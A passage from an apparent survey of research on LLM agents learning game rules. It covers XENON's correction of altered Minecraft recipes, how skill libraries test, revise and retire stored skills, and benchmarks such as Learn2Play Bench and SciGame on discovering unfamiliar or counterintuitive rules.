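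After 3,000 steps, XENON's accuracy averaged about 0.97 over 15 runs at every level of rule changes, or roughly 65 of the 67 items. The other agents did worse as the team changed more rules.

Those other agents included versions of DECKARD and ADAM that Lee and colleagues had changed considerably. Their DECKARD has no reinforcement learning. Their ADAM starts with an empty inventory and, before trying a new item, must collect eight of every material it has already used, whereas the original is given its materials. They also don't mention ADAM's interventions when describing their version. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how the original agents would have done.

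A more informative test replaced only XENON's correction methods. In "self-correction", the language model is given recent failures and asked to revise its answer. The test used the altered rules of level 3.

| Corrects requirements | Corrects actions | Ordinary rules | Altered recipes | Altered actions | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XENON | XENON | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| XENON | self-correction | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
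| XENON | nothing | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| self-correction | XENON | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| nothing | XENON | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| nothing | nothing | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

When the language model had to correct its own choice of actions, accuracy was 0.93 with ordinary actions (about 62 items) and 0.12 with altered ones (about 8 items). Most of this drop must have been indirect, because only seven items had new rules. The altered recipes included those for the stone and iron pickaxes, which most later items depend on.

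Self-correction of requirements also did badly when the recipes changed, with accuracy falling from 0.57 to 0.30. Lee and colleagues call self-correction ineffective in such cases, which is too strong for this one. Accuracy with no correction was 0.13, so the language model's own revisions raised the number of correct items from about 9 to 20. With altered actions, however, self-correction did no better than no correction.

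### Why self-correction failed

In the published examples, the model repeats its mistakes. In one, the agent had failed to mine an iron nugget. The prompt listed its inventory, which contained a crafting table, two iron ingots and two iron ore, and showed what three similar items require. Qwen again answered that a nugget requires iron ore and a crafting table. When asked why mining had failed, it answered that there was not enough ore, although the inventory contained some, and then chose mining again. The agent could have crafted the nugget immediately from the ingots it already had.

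In another example, the agent tried to craft charcoal from eight logs, which failed because charcoal comes from smelting logs. Qwen again proposed crafting it from eight logs. Its explanation for the failure was that the agent already had enough charcoal.

However, the charcoal prompt mistakenly lists mining an iron nugget both as one of the three ways to get charcoal and as the plan that failed. This may be a slip made in preparing the paper, but if the experiments used the same text, it would have confused the model. The general prompts also don't warn that the rules might be unusual, so Qwen had no reason to suspect that a pickaxe might be made in a furnace. Tang and colleagues, by contrast, told their agents in Mars that the game contradicted common sense.

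Model size probably matters too. The team tested self-correction only with small models (7 billion and 4 billion parameters). GPT-4 Turbo handled altered recipes well in ADAM, but it had inventory records to work from. Neither experiment shows how well a large model would do if its only feedback were that it had failed.

Even the 7-billion-parameter model corrected itself fairly well in an easier game. In TextWorld Cooking, an agent follows a recipe but has to discover which of only six tools and nine commands each step requires, such as using a stove to cook a pepper. Self-correction completed 75% of episodes, compared with 9% for the adapted DECKARD and 100% for XENON.

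XENON hardly depended on the quality of the model. Its accuracy in MC-TextWorld stayed near its maximum when Lee and colleagues used the 4-billion-parameter model and supplied one human-written plan instead of three. With a controller that never fails, the correction procedures can make up for very poor guesses by the model.

### Rules that change halfway through

In the main tests, the altered rules stayed constant throughout a run. An appendix goes further and changes them during a run. The agents played under ordinary rules for 1,500 steps, and then the rules switched to level 3 for another 1,500. This table shows how much of the new knowledge about the seven changed items each agent acquired:

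| Agent | Recipes changed | Actions changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| XENON | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Adapted ADAM | 83% | 0% | 0% |
| Self-correction | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Adapted DECKARD | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| No memory of actions | 29% | 0% | 0% |

Self-correction looks much better here than in the earlier test, at least for recipes. Some of that may be luck, since the two agents at the bottom of the table relearned 29% and 49% without ever revising their guesses. They may have been carrying the new ingredient when they tried the recipe.

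The test also didn't require agents to notice that rules had changed, which is the hardest part of coping with a change. The team told every agent which items had new rules, but not what the new rules were.

XENON's formulas suggest that it could take a long time to react without being told what has changed. Suppose the agent has crafted a stone pickaxe 20 times when the recipe changes from sticks to coal. XENON would treat crafting as a valid action until the 22nd failure. Mining and smelting would then have to fail twice each, so XENON would start to revise the recipe only after 26 failures. A long record of success protects against an unreliable controller, but it also makes outdated knowledge harder to discard. As described in the paper, XENON also records an item's requirements only when it first obtains the item, so it would have to erase the earlier success before it could store the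 new recipe. Being told what has changed presumably allows it to do so.

Another experiment resembles GITM working from an outdated knowledge base. All the agents started with a correct graph of the ordinary game, but the simulator used level 3 recipes. XENON obtained far more of the 67 items in an episode than the others did. The others kept failing at the altered pickaxes and everything that requires them, so accurate knowledge of the old rules was not enough without a way to correct it.

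### More than three actions

XENON's reasoning requires far fewer failures because it has only three actions to consider. With a threshold of 2, XENON must fail six times to rule out every action for a new item and turn to the item's requirements. If there were 45 actions, it would have to fail 90 times.

Lee and colleagues tested XENON with additional actions such as "harvest", "hunt" and "place". It still reached high accuracy but needed many more steps. Adding goal items slowed it much less.

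| Goal items | Actions | Approximate steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| 67 | 3 | 1,400 |
| 100 | 3 | 2,100 |
| 120 | 3 | 2,600 |
| 67 | 15 | 4,000 |
| 67 | 30 | 7,000 |
| 67 | 45 | 10,000 |

The team suggests lowering the threshold, or revising the requirements after a fixed number of failures even if some actions remain untried. Either change would save time but make XENON more likely to attribute a failure to the requirements when the action was wrong.

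The language model is more useful when there are many actions to choose from. In a separate test, agents were given the correct graph and only had to choose the right action for each item on the way to a goal involving redstone, a mineral used in devices such as pistons and compasses. XENON always succeeded in about 50 steps, whether it had 3 actions or 45. Choosing at random and remembering the results worked well with few actions but became slow and unreliable with many. The language model alone never succeeded, and neither did self-correction, because the model kept choosing the same wrong actions. Its guesses helped XENON choose what to try next, but only after XENON had removed the actions that had already failed.

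### An unreliable controller

The full game adds the problem of gathering materials. Lee and colleagues ran XENON for 400 episodes under ordinary rules with each of two controllers. One, in Mineflayer, consists of hand-written functions like those in ADAM. The other, in MineRL, is STEVE-1, a trained model that turns short written instructions into keyboard and mouse input, though crafting and smelting remain single actions. The accuracies were approximately:

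| Agent | STEVE-1 in MineRL | Functions in Mineflayer |
|---|---|---|
| XENON | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Self-correction | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Adapted DECKARD | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Adapted ADAM | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The adapted ADAM shows how a controller can stop an agent from learning rules. One of the human-written plans uses gold ingots, so this agent had to gather eight of them before trying anything new. The controller, STEVE-1, never collected more than seven in an episode. The agent never tested a new recipe, so its result doesn't show whether it could have learned one.

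XENON had a similar problem with redstone. Qwen's guesses for the six redstone items were entirely wrong, and XENON couldn't borrow redstone from the recipes of similar items because none of the items it had obtained required it. XENON could only gather eight units of every known material, and it might pick up some redstone on the way. STEVE-1 couldn't manage this, so XENON learned none of the six recipes. It learned five with the better controller in Mineflayer and all six in MC-TextWorld.

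### What a missing recipe costs

After the learning phase in MineRL, the team gave XENON each of the 67 items as a goal and compared the results with those of a version that had the correct graph from the start.

| Goals | Success with learned graph | Success with correct graph |
|---|---|---|
| Wood | 85% | 95% |
| Stone | 81% | 93% |
| Iron | 46% | 83% |
| Gold | 74% | 73% |
| Diamond | 64% | 75% |
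| Armour | 28% | 61% |
| Redstone | 0% | 75% |
| Overall | 54% | 79% |

Success rates varied sharply between items, which the averages don't show. With the learned graph, XENON made most iron tools in 75% to 90% of attempts, but it never made a bucket, a hopper or shears. It failed every attempt at 23 of the 67 goals. With the correct graph, it obtained 21 of those 23 items at least some of the time, including the bucket in 89% of attempts. A missing or wrong recipe seems to rule an item out, however well the agent carries out the rest of the plan. The redstone items with no successes were attempted only 3 to 19 times each, but more attempts would hardly have helped without the recipes.

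XENON's planning method also helps on its own. When the team ran an earlier agent, Optimus-1, with the same language model and the correct graph, it succeeded in 34% of attempts, while XENON succeeded in 79%. Optimus-1 has the model write the whole plan at once. In 44% of its failed episodes the plan left out a necessary step, and in 37% it used a wrong action. XENON takes its list of steps from the graph and asks the model for one action at a time, much as GITM does with its goal tree, and it left out no steps.

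All these success rates come from a version of MineRL in which extra ore appears near the agent. Lee and colleagues adopted this change from Optimus-1 so that the difficulty of finding rare materials would not affect their comparison of planners. In the standard game, XENON with the correct graph succeeded in 24% of attempts at iron items and never obtained anything in the gold or diamond groups. A planner that always produced a correct plan reached only 27% with iron and also obtained nothing in the gold or diamond groups, so even complete knowledge of the rules was not enough to get a diamond with STEVE-1 as the controller.

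## Later skill libraries: testing, revising and removing what was stored

XENON keeps its knowledge in a graph, so correcting a recipe means changing one entry. Voyager's skill library is harder to correct because several programs can contain the same outdated rule, and Voyager never retests a program after its first success. For example, several programs might still use sticks to craft a stone pickaxe after the recipe has changed to require coal instead.

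Later systems have stricter rules about which skills they store, and some also revise and remove stored skills. Most of these systems work outside Minecraft, on office tasks, software or robots, but the same rules could apply to a library of crafting programs. Good evidence shows that testing improves a library while its environment stays the same, but there is little evidence that these systems can detect when a rule has changed.

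### Odyssey's hand-written skills

*Odyssey* (2024) presents a Minecraft agent whose designers wrote the skill library themselves. The library has 40 primitive skills, compared with 18 in Voyager by the paper's count. Of the 40, 32 carry out operations and eight handle position and orientation, which are hard to judge without a picture. The library also has 183 compositional skills, which combine the primitives into tasks such as `mineDiamond` and `craftIronPickaxe`.

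The main benefit of Odyssey's library is that it lets a weaker language model play Minecraft. Without the library, a model with 8 billion parameters mostly failed to write working code, according to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that write programs for robots and other physical systems. With the library, the model can choose from programs that people have already written.

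But an agent with hand-written skills depends on what its designers anticipated, and they wrote the skills for the ordinary game. If the pickaxe recipe changed, the pickaxe skill would probably fail until a person rewrote it. One edit might be enough if other skills call that skill instead of repeating its steps. The agent would not have learned either the old recipe or the new one.

### Stricter tests before a skill is stored

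*MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for tasks such as data analysis and document processing. Its skills are written instructions, often with scripts attached. When the agent writes a script, it can write unit tests, which are short programs that check whether the script gives the expected result. A skill with unit tests can't enter the library until it passes them. Other skills get a weaker check, such as whether they run properly in an isolated environment.

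On 75 tasks from the SkillsBench benchmark, the agent scored 47.0% without skills, 53.4% with skills it had written and 59.7% with skills written by people. It managed to write skills for only 47 tasks, and the other 28 counted as zero. On those 47, its own skills raised its score from 74.9% to 85.2%, compared with 81.2% for human-written skills. The figures imply that it also scored zero on the other 28 without skills. Its own skills therefore made it more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes do, but didn't enable it to do new ones. Lin and colleagues tested each skill on the task it came from, so these results don't show whether the skills still work when conditions change.

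*ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a robot-programming system that shares four authors with Voyager. One agent repairs a failing program and proposes the repair as a skill, with a description of when to use it. A fresh agent then uses the skill to attempt the original task from several starting positions, and the skill enters the library only if this agent reproduces the success. In Mars, a check like this would probably have caught the stored plan to get wood from trees, because an agent following it would have found no wood.

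Using Claude Opus 4.6, ASPIRE succeeded in 4.7% of attempts at a set of long, unfamiliar tasks when its library was empty, and in 30.5% when it had skills learned from 90 other tasks. More skills didn't always help. On one version of a task that involves turning on a stove and placing a pot on it, success fell from 68% to 26% as the number of source tasks grew from 50 to 90. The language model also matters a lot. ASPIRE succeeded in 97.9% of attempts when it used Claude Opus 5.5 and could practise the long tasks directly.

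*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) improves a single document of instructions instead of collecting many skills. One language model attempts tasks using the document, while another studies the results and proposes a few edits. The system tests the edited document on a separate set of tasks and keeps it only if it scores strictly higher. The second model also receives a list of recently rejected edits and the drop in score each one caused, so it can avoid repeating them. With GPT-5.5, the average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.8% to 82.3%, and the finished documents contained only one to four accepted edits.

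### How much testing helps while the rules stay the same

Those gains come from whole systems, so they don't show how much the tests contributed. Experiments that remove one part of a system are more informative. Li and colleagues report several such experiments for two robot systems, RoboBridge and Skill2Real. The RoboBridge results come from two sets of tasks.

| System | Part removed | Success with it | Success without it |
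|---|---|---|---|
| RoboBridge, first set | testing before a skill is replaced | 83% | 69% |
| RoboBridge, second set | testing before a skill is replaced | 94% | 63% |
| RoboBridge, first set | revising old skills | 83% | 44% |
| RoboBridge, second set | revising old skills | 94% | 57% |
| Skill2Real | testing updates on new layouts | 56.3% | 43.0% |
| Skill2Real | diagnosing skills with simulator data | 56.3% | 39.0% |

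Testing helped in every comparison. RoboBridge did worse without it, and worse still when it could add skills but not revise them. In a stable setting, then, a library benefits from both keeping out bad skills and improving existing ones.

An agent can accept many changes without making progress. Li and colleagues describe a robot agent that accepted 57 changes over 123 rounds but never completed its target task in 486 attempts.

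### Why raw experience helps less than expected

Instead of writing skills, an agent could put records of its earlier attempts in the prompt, a method called experience replay. *LifelongAgentBench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that learn over many tasks, found that replay can improve performance, but the records take up a lot of memory and prompt space, especially for long tasks. Smaller models and those optimised for reasoning also benefit less.

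*SimSkill* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the benchmark's finding as a problem of irrelevant content and limited prompt length. For example, a full record of making an iron pickaxe might include a long search for trees and a fight with a zombie. The model has to pick out the few steps that matter, and every extra record leaves less room in the prompt for the current task.

Turning records into skills may reduce cost more than it improves success. Li and colleagues cite EmbodiedEvo, a robot agent that succeeded in 30.2% of attempts when it used organised skills and lessons, and in 29.8% when it used its raw history. The organised version cost 53% less per attempt.

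Raw records preserve evidence that a skill leaves out, such as which items disappeared during crafting, and this could help an agent work out a new recipe. But if the prompt contains twenty old successes with sticks and one new success with coal, the agent may still use sticks.

### What happens to a skill that stops working

If the environment changes after a skill is stored, the rules for admitting the skill matter less than whether something prompts the system to check it again.

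| System | What leads to a revision | What leads to removal |
|---|---|---|
| Voyager | a new program with the same name | nothing |
| MUSE-Autoskill | a failed test or a wrong result in use | repeated failure or long disuse |
| SkillOpt | a proposed edit that raises the score | an edit that deletes the instruction and raises the score |
| ASPIRE | no routine retesting of stored skills | nothing |

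MUSE-Autoskill has the clearest response to a failure. If its pickaxe skill stopped working after the change to coal, the failure could trigger a revision, and the agent could add a note to the skill's memory file, which it would receive whenever it loaded the skill again. But if the model had written a unit test that requires two sticks, the test would reject a correct program that uses coal, and the agent would have to revise the test as well.

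SkillOpt's rule could also block a correct repair, depending on when the system measured the old score. Suppose these were the results:

```
old document, old recipe:      90%   (score on record)
old document, new recipe:      40%   (not measured)
edited document, new recipe:   85%
```

The edit more than doubles the agent's success rate under the new recipe, to 85%, but the system would reject it because the old document's recorded score is 90%. To avoid this, the system would have to retest the old document after the recipe changed, on tasks that use the new recipe.

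ASPIRE would keep the outdated skill. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that it checks each skill only once and that some skills may become outdated or misleading as the library grows. They recommend that future systems retest skills and remove bad ones.

Other systems have more explicit rules for removal. *Selm* (2026) describes a library that moves skills to a "graveyard" when their measured usefulness falls too low. A removed skill can't return under the same identity, which keeps a bad skill from repeatedly entering and leaving the library. This rule suits a stable environment better than a changing one, because if a recipe changed and later changed back, the correct program might be in the graveyard.

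*SkillOps* (2026) uses records of past runs to calculate a health score for each skill, then merges, repairs or retires skills, or adds checks to them. It can also pass a warning from one skill to others that depend on it. In Minecraft, repeated failures of a pickaxe program could raise the risk score of an iron-mining program that calls it. But the scores depend on use, so a program that hasn't run since the rule changed may still appear healthy.

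### Tools that change between versions

In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on tools that change between versions. The tools come from servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside software. The team studied the release histories of 515 servers and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools by the latest version and removed another 22.1%.

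The benchmark has 201 tasks and 123 servers with a total of 1,272 tools. A language model rewrote the servers' code using 11 types of change, such as adding a tool, changing its inputs or rewording its description. Twelve models attempted the tasks with the original servers, after three rounds of changes and after five. Another model scored how well they fulfilled each task, from 1 to 10. Four of the results were:

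| Model | Original tools | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 | +2.2% |

In one task, an agent had to find train tickets from Beijing to Shanghai. With the ticket tool's original description, it searched by city and found every train. The revised description still listed names as accepted input, but it also mentioned another tool for looking up station codes. The agent looked up the codes and searched for trains between just two stations, and its score fell from 10 to 5.

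As this example shows, the benchmark does not test outdated skills. The rewritten servers were supposed to remain compatible with old calls, and the agents started each task with current tool descriptions and no skills saved from an earlier version. The lower scores show that changes can confuse an agent even when its old method would still work. A library of saved calls might have helped here, though it would do harm if a recipe had changed.

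The types of change that lowered scores most support this reading. Adding a tool lowered scores by 0.96 points on average, while removing one lowered them by only 0.13. Adding a memory module to GPT-5.4 raised its score after five rounds from 6.24 to 6.71, recovering about half of the points it had lost.

The team also tested 50 real historical server versions. GPT-5.4 scored 6.63 with these and 7.56 with the current versions. The lower scores came from the older tools, though Liu, Hu and colleagues take this as confirmation of their main result. If the team wrote the tasks for the current servers, the older versions may have suited those tasks less well. The comparison shows that results depend on the version, but it is weak evidence about how agents adapt to updates.

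### Detecting a changed rule

*SoK*, a survey from February 2026, found that few systems tried to detect outdated skills before those skills failed. A few months later, *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduced SkillGuard, which tries to do this. It looks for the assumptions a skill depends on, such as a software version or web address, and checks whether they still hold. It ignores values that appear only in comments or examples, because changes to those do no harm.

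In one test, SkillGuard received a list of changes to match to the skills. With the best language model, it found 76% of the changes that mattered and raised no false alarms. In a harder test with 49 real skills, it had no list and checked public sources such as software registries instead. It flagged 14 skills as outdated, including 12 of the 22 that the team had originally labelled outdated. The team later concluded that the other two flagged skills were outdated as well.

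A language model repaired many more skills when it was told which assumption no longer held. In one round, it repaired 10% of skills when told only that they were outdated, 60% when given a plain description of the change, and 78% when given SkillGuard's record, although the difference between the last two wasn't statistically significant. When the rules changed halfway through a run, Lee and colleagues gave XENON similar help by telling it which items were affected.

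SkillGuard would have little to check in an altered Minecraft world. If an experimenter changes a recipe without publishing the new one, no registry lists it, and the agent can discover it only by crafting.

Even a fully documented change is hard to apply. In *Repo2Skill-Evo*, Duan, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave six models sets of skills for using software packages, along with all the code changes in a later release. Each of the 105 releases they chose made some of the instructions outdated, with a median of 92 outdated lines. The main score combines the share of outdated lines that a model changed with the share of its changes that were to outdated lines. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 69.7%. GPT-5.4 changed more of the outdated lines (74.6%), but only 55.7% of the lines it changed were outdated. Newer models may do better, as they did in ASPIRE.

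The most direct evidence about stored programs comes from SEAR, a robotics benchmark that Li and colleagues describe. Researchers reran programs that had succeeded 94.4% of the time, without letting the agent revise them. The success rate fell to 66.0% with hidden hardware faults and to 9% after the camera was moved, because the programs never checked the camera's position. These results show how badly stored code can fail after a change, but not whether an agent could have detected the cause and repaired its library.

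Li and colleagues found no robot study that made a controlled change and then counted how many stored skills still worked. The Minecraft experiments have a similar gap. Yu and Lu altered recipes but kept them fixed throughout each run. XENON was tested with a change partway through a run, but it stores a graph instead of programs.

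## Learn2Play Bench and Lomekwi: how newer models learn unfamiliar rules

The agents that had trouble with altered rules in ADAM, Mars and XENON ran on versions of GPT-4 or on small open-weight models. The models of 2026 are much stronger and might learn a changed recipe easily. The most direct test would be to run one of them in Minecraft with altered recipes, but no study published in 2026 appears to have done this.

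The available evidence comes from ordinary Minecraft and from other games and puzzles whose rules no model could have learned in training. In most of these tests, stronger models learn more from experience, and the best outscore the average person. But they still miss many rules, and they do especially badly when a rule contradicts one they already know.

### Newer models in ordinary Minecraft

In *MineNPC-Task* (Mohan Doss, Xu and colleagues, 2026), eight experienced players gave a GPT-4o agent jobs such as mining, building and fetching. The agent divided 44 tasks into 216 sub-tasks and failed 71 of them, about a third. Of the 52 failures in the published breakdown, 24 came from faulty code, 10 involved a missing or misused tool, and the rest came from misunderstandings, unclear references such as "the block I'm looking at", and navigation. Only the tool failures look like possible gaps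 in the model's knowledge of the game's rules. The team tested no other model, so the result doesn't show whether newer ones do better.

Ju and colleagues compared 18 models in MineExplorer, which leaves out tasks that depend heavily on knowledge of Minecraft. The models see the screen and have three minutes per task. In tasks with several steps, the instructions leave out some of the steps. The seven best models completed these percentages of tasks:

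| Model | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78 | 33 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74 | 29 | 15 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55 | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46 | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 45 | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41 | 11 | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40 | 10 | 8 | 3 |

The others were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, GPT-4.1, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Llama 3.2 90B and four versions of Qwen 3 VL. None completed more than 6% of the multi-step tasks.

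If Claude Opus 4.6 completed each step 78% of the time, independently of the others, it would finish a little over a third of the four-step tasks. It finished 12%, so leaving the steps unstated seems to make the tasks harder. But navigation was its most common failure, and misidentifying the goal accounted for only about 10% of failed steps. Claude Opus 4.6 may also have had an advantage, because it helped design the tasks, and people watched it play to decide which tasks were faulty and should be removed.

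*Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing rule discovery in Minecraft. Its agents build redstone circuits that light lamps together or in a set order. Models know roughly how redstone works but often don't know the details, for example that a signal disappears after 15 blocks unless a repeater renews it, and that each repeater adds a delay. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 all levelled off at a success rate of around 26%.

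Hints about what to investigate, without the answers, raised Gemini 3 Pro's success rate from 26% to 52.5%. Adding a second agent that ran controlled experiments raised it to 64%. Gemini could apparently work out many of the rules once it knew what to investigate. The team notes that a program could alter Minecraft's rules to prevent memorised solutions, but these circuits follow the ordinary rules.

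### Learn2Play Bench: twenty games with hidden rules

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 20 text games with new or counterintuitive rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, but hard work doesn't. The agent receives a goal and a list of possible actions, and has to infer the rules from what happens. GemForge is the game most similar to crafting in Minecraft. The player combines ingredients into gems, and then gems into more valuable gems, without knowing the recipes.

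An agent plays each of the 15 easier games five times in a row and each of the five hardest ten times. It can use what it learned in earlier plays, but its model's parameters don't change. The team converts each score to a percentage of a reference score, which for most games is the highest possible, and calculates four measures:

```
scores in five plays:   20, 30, 50, 60, 70

peak:      70
average:   46
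gain:      average of last two - average of first two
           = 65 - 25 = 40
slope:     the best-fitting line rises 13 points per play
```

When a model plays a game ten times, its gain is measured by comparing the last three plays with the first three. Each game gets three separate trials, and the hardest games count three times as much as the others.

The main comparison ran eleven models in OpenCode, a coding agent that lets a model run commands and use files. The last two rows show human results.

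| Player | Peak | Average | Gain | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 | 5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 | 5.88 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | 21.3 | 5.13 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 | 6.30 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.0 | 52.2 | 19.8 | 5.37 |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5 | 50.2 | 17.1 | 4.24 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 58.3 | 39.9 | 10.7 | 2.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 41.1 | 14.5 | 3.71 |
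| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.9 | 35.6 | 15.7 | 3.72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.2 | 38.2 | 14.7 | 3.66 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 | 1.83 |
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 | 7.33 |
| Average person | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 | 2.72 |

The models with the highest peaks also tended to improve the most. The top four gained 21 to 25 points, while GPT-5 Mini gained 9. Differences among those four are small compared with the variation between trials, so Qwen's lead in gain and slope could be luck.

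The improvement seems to come from experience. In a separate setup that kept nothing between plays, Kimi K3 gained 0.3 points and Claude Opus 5 lost 5.1.

The software around the model also made a large difference. GPT-5.6 Sol's peak rose from 57.0 in OpenCode to 74.3 in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, and its gain rose from 14.5 to 22.2. Claude Opus 5 reached a peak of 81.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code. A poor result in Minecraft may therefore be due as much to the agent's design as to its model.

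### Comparing agents with people

Each game had 21 to 30 human players, all college students. The average person peaked at 43.6, below ten of the eleven models. Li and colleagues emphasise that the best people reached higher peaks than any agent, but the best person is the highest scorer in each game, a different player each time and chosen afterwards, whereas the agents' peaks are averages over three trials.

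The team also compared the three best human players in each game with six agents built on Claude Opus 5, using games that always started from the same situation. People varied their actions more from one play to the next. After a drop in score, they set a new personal best on the next play in 13 of 39 cases (33%), while the agents did so in 52 of 238 (22%). The team suggests that people explore more and agents more often repeat what has worked. That may be right, but selecting people for their high peak scores also favours those who set new records. With only 39 human cases, the difference could also be due to chance.

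### How much the agents understood

A high score doesn't prove that an agent has found the rules. Li and colleagues also searched the logs for evidence of rule discovery, but they don't give an overall success rate because their criteria differ between games. For some games an agent had to work out the complete rule, while for others a successful strategy could count. One good trial was enough for a positive label. The team didn't label Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

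In Poisoner, the player serves dishes to a king whose tastes are unknown. The logs show that Kimi K3 compared the dishes he had accepted and worked out that sourness didn't matter. It then ruled out temperature and tested saltiness. In several plays, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at all three banquets, although the king had rejected some of the dishes listed first.

Models sometimes found a rule but still planned poorly. In Haunted Inn, Claude Opus 5 knew which guests couldn't stay in which rooms, but it assigned rooms one at a time and left no safe room for the last guest. In the next play, it reserved rooms for the guests with the fewest options.

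### When a stored lesson stops exploration

Li and colleagues also compared six ways of keeping experience between plays. These results are averages over Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5 Mini:

| Method | What it keeps | Peak | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | written reflections on each play | 60.0 | 41.2 | 10.0 |
| EvoTest | a revised prompt and a program that tracks the game | 58.7 | 43.7 | 6.2 |
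| Memory | complete records | 57.6 | 44.5 | 11.4 |
| ReasoningBank | general lessons | 57.3 | 39.3 | 6.7 |
| Naive | nothing | 52.3 | 33.0 | −1.6 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | procedures from successful plays | 51.3 | 34.6 | 0.8 |

Agent Workflow Memory is the method most like a skill library, because it stores reusable procedures and ignores failures. It did little better than keeping no memory. This resembles the result in Mars, where an agent that also learned from failures did better than the skill library when task dependencies changed.

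Complete records did best on all four measures with Kimi K3. But with Claude Opus 5, both EvoTest and Reflexion had higher peaks and averages than complete records. The results support the team's claim that raw records can beat more elaborate methods, but don't show that they usually do.

A case from GemForge shows how a summary can do harm. An agent using EvoTest and Claude Opus 5 combined jade with opal and got worthless slag. It had tried no other combination of gems, but its prompt later included a rule against combining any gems of the second or third tier. The rule excluded at least one combination that would have worked. The agent scored 83 out of a possible 791 in each of its last three plays. False rules in WALL-E 2.0 could stop exploration in the same way.

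Agents can also make this mistake without summarising their experience. In OpenCode, Claude Opus 5 concluded from one failed combination that it should "never combine tier-3 gems", and then repeated a plan worth 426 points. Li and colleagues caution that the EvoTest case doesn't prove that summaries caused the overall differences between methods.

They suggest linking each stored rule to the events that support it, so that the agent can reconsider the evidence. The experimenting agent built by Zhou and colleagues already keeps similar notes, in which each entry gives a rule, the experimental evidence, the conditions under which the rule applies and an example. This format led to better results than free-form summaries.

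### New situations under the same rules

In ten of the Learn2Play games, the menus, characters or layouts change between plays but the rules stay the same. To measure the effect, Li and colleagues also ran versions in which nothing changed. The table shows how many points per play the agents improved, over ten plays:

| Agent | Same situation | New situations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.10 | 3.51 |
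| Qwen 3.8 Max | 3.16 | 3.57 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.50 | 2.76 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.49 | 2.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.90 | 2.23 |

Claude Sonnet 5 improved fastest when the situation stayed the same, but its rate of improvement fell by more than half when the situation changed. In SynergyCorp, a game about pleasing a series of bosses, Claude Opus 5 learned which items on a boss's desk predict what the boss likes. It could then often choose correctly at once with new bosses, and it got the maximum score of 137. Claude Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences and scored 67.

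This is like moving Voyager to a new Minecraft world, where the terrain changes but the recipes don't. Learn2Play's rules never change after the agent has learned them, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can discard a rule that used to be correct.

### Finding a rule and using it

*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) separates two possible difficulties, finding the rules and acting on them. Its 70 short text games hide both the rules and the goal. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. Many include a practice mode in which the player can experiment without using up the steps allowed for a level.

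Claude Opus 5 won 50 games, Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18, and the weakest model, Qwen 3.6 27B, won one. When the team gave Gemini a short description of the rules and the goal, but no advice on strategy, it won 69, so finding the rules was its main difficulty. At least one person beat each game on a first attempt, which shows that the games are solvable but not that most people would solve them.

Being told the rules helped GPT-4 less in Mars, where the rules contradicted common sense. A newer model may be better at following instructions, but most of the rules in DiG-bench also conflict little with what it already knows.

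### Altered versions of familiar laws

*SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tests unlearning more directly. It takes scientific laws and creates an altered version of each, for instance by changing an exponent or adding an interaction between two inputs. The model has to work out the formula from a few observations. Some of the laws are well known, and others come from papers published between late April and mid-September 2026, too recently for the models to have learned them in training.

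With observations that the team had chosen, nine models found the exact formula in these percentages of attempts, on average:

| Laws | Original version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Well known | 58.6 | 0 |
| Recent | 21.3 | 8.9 |

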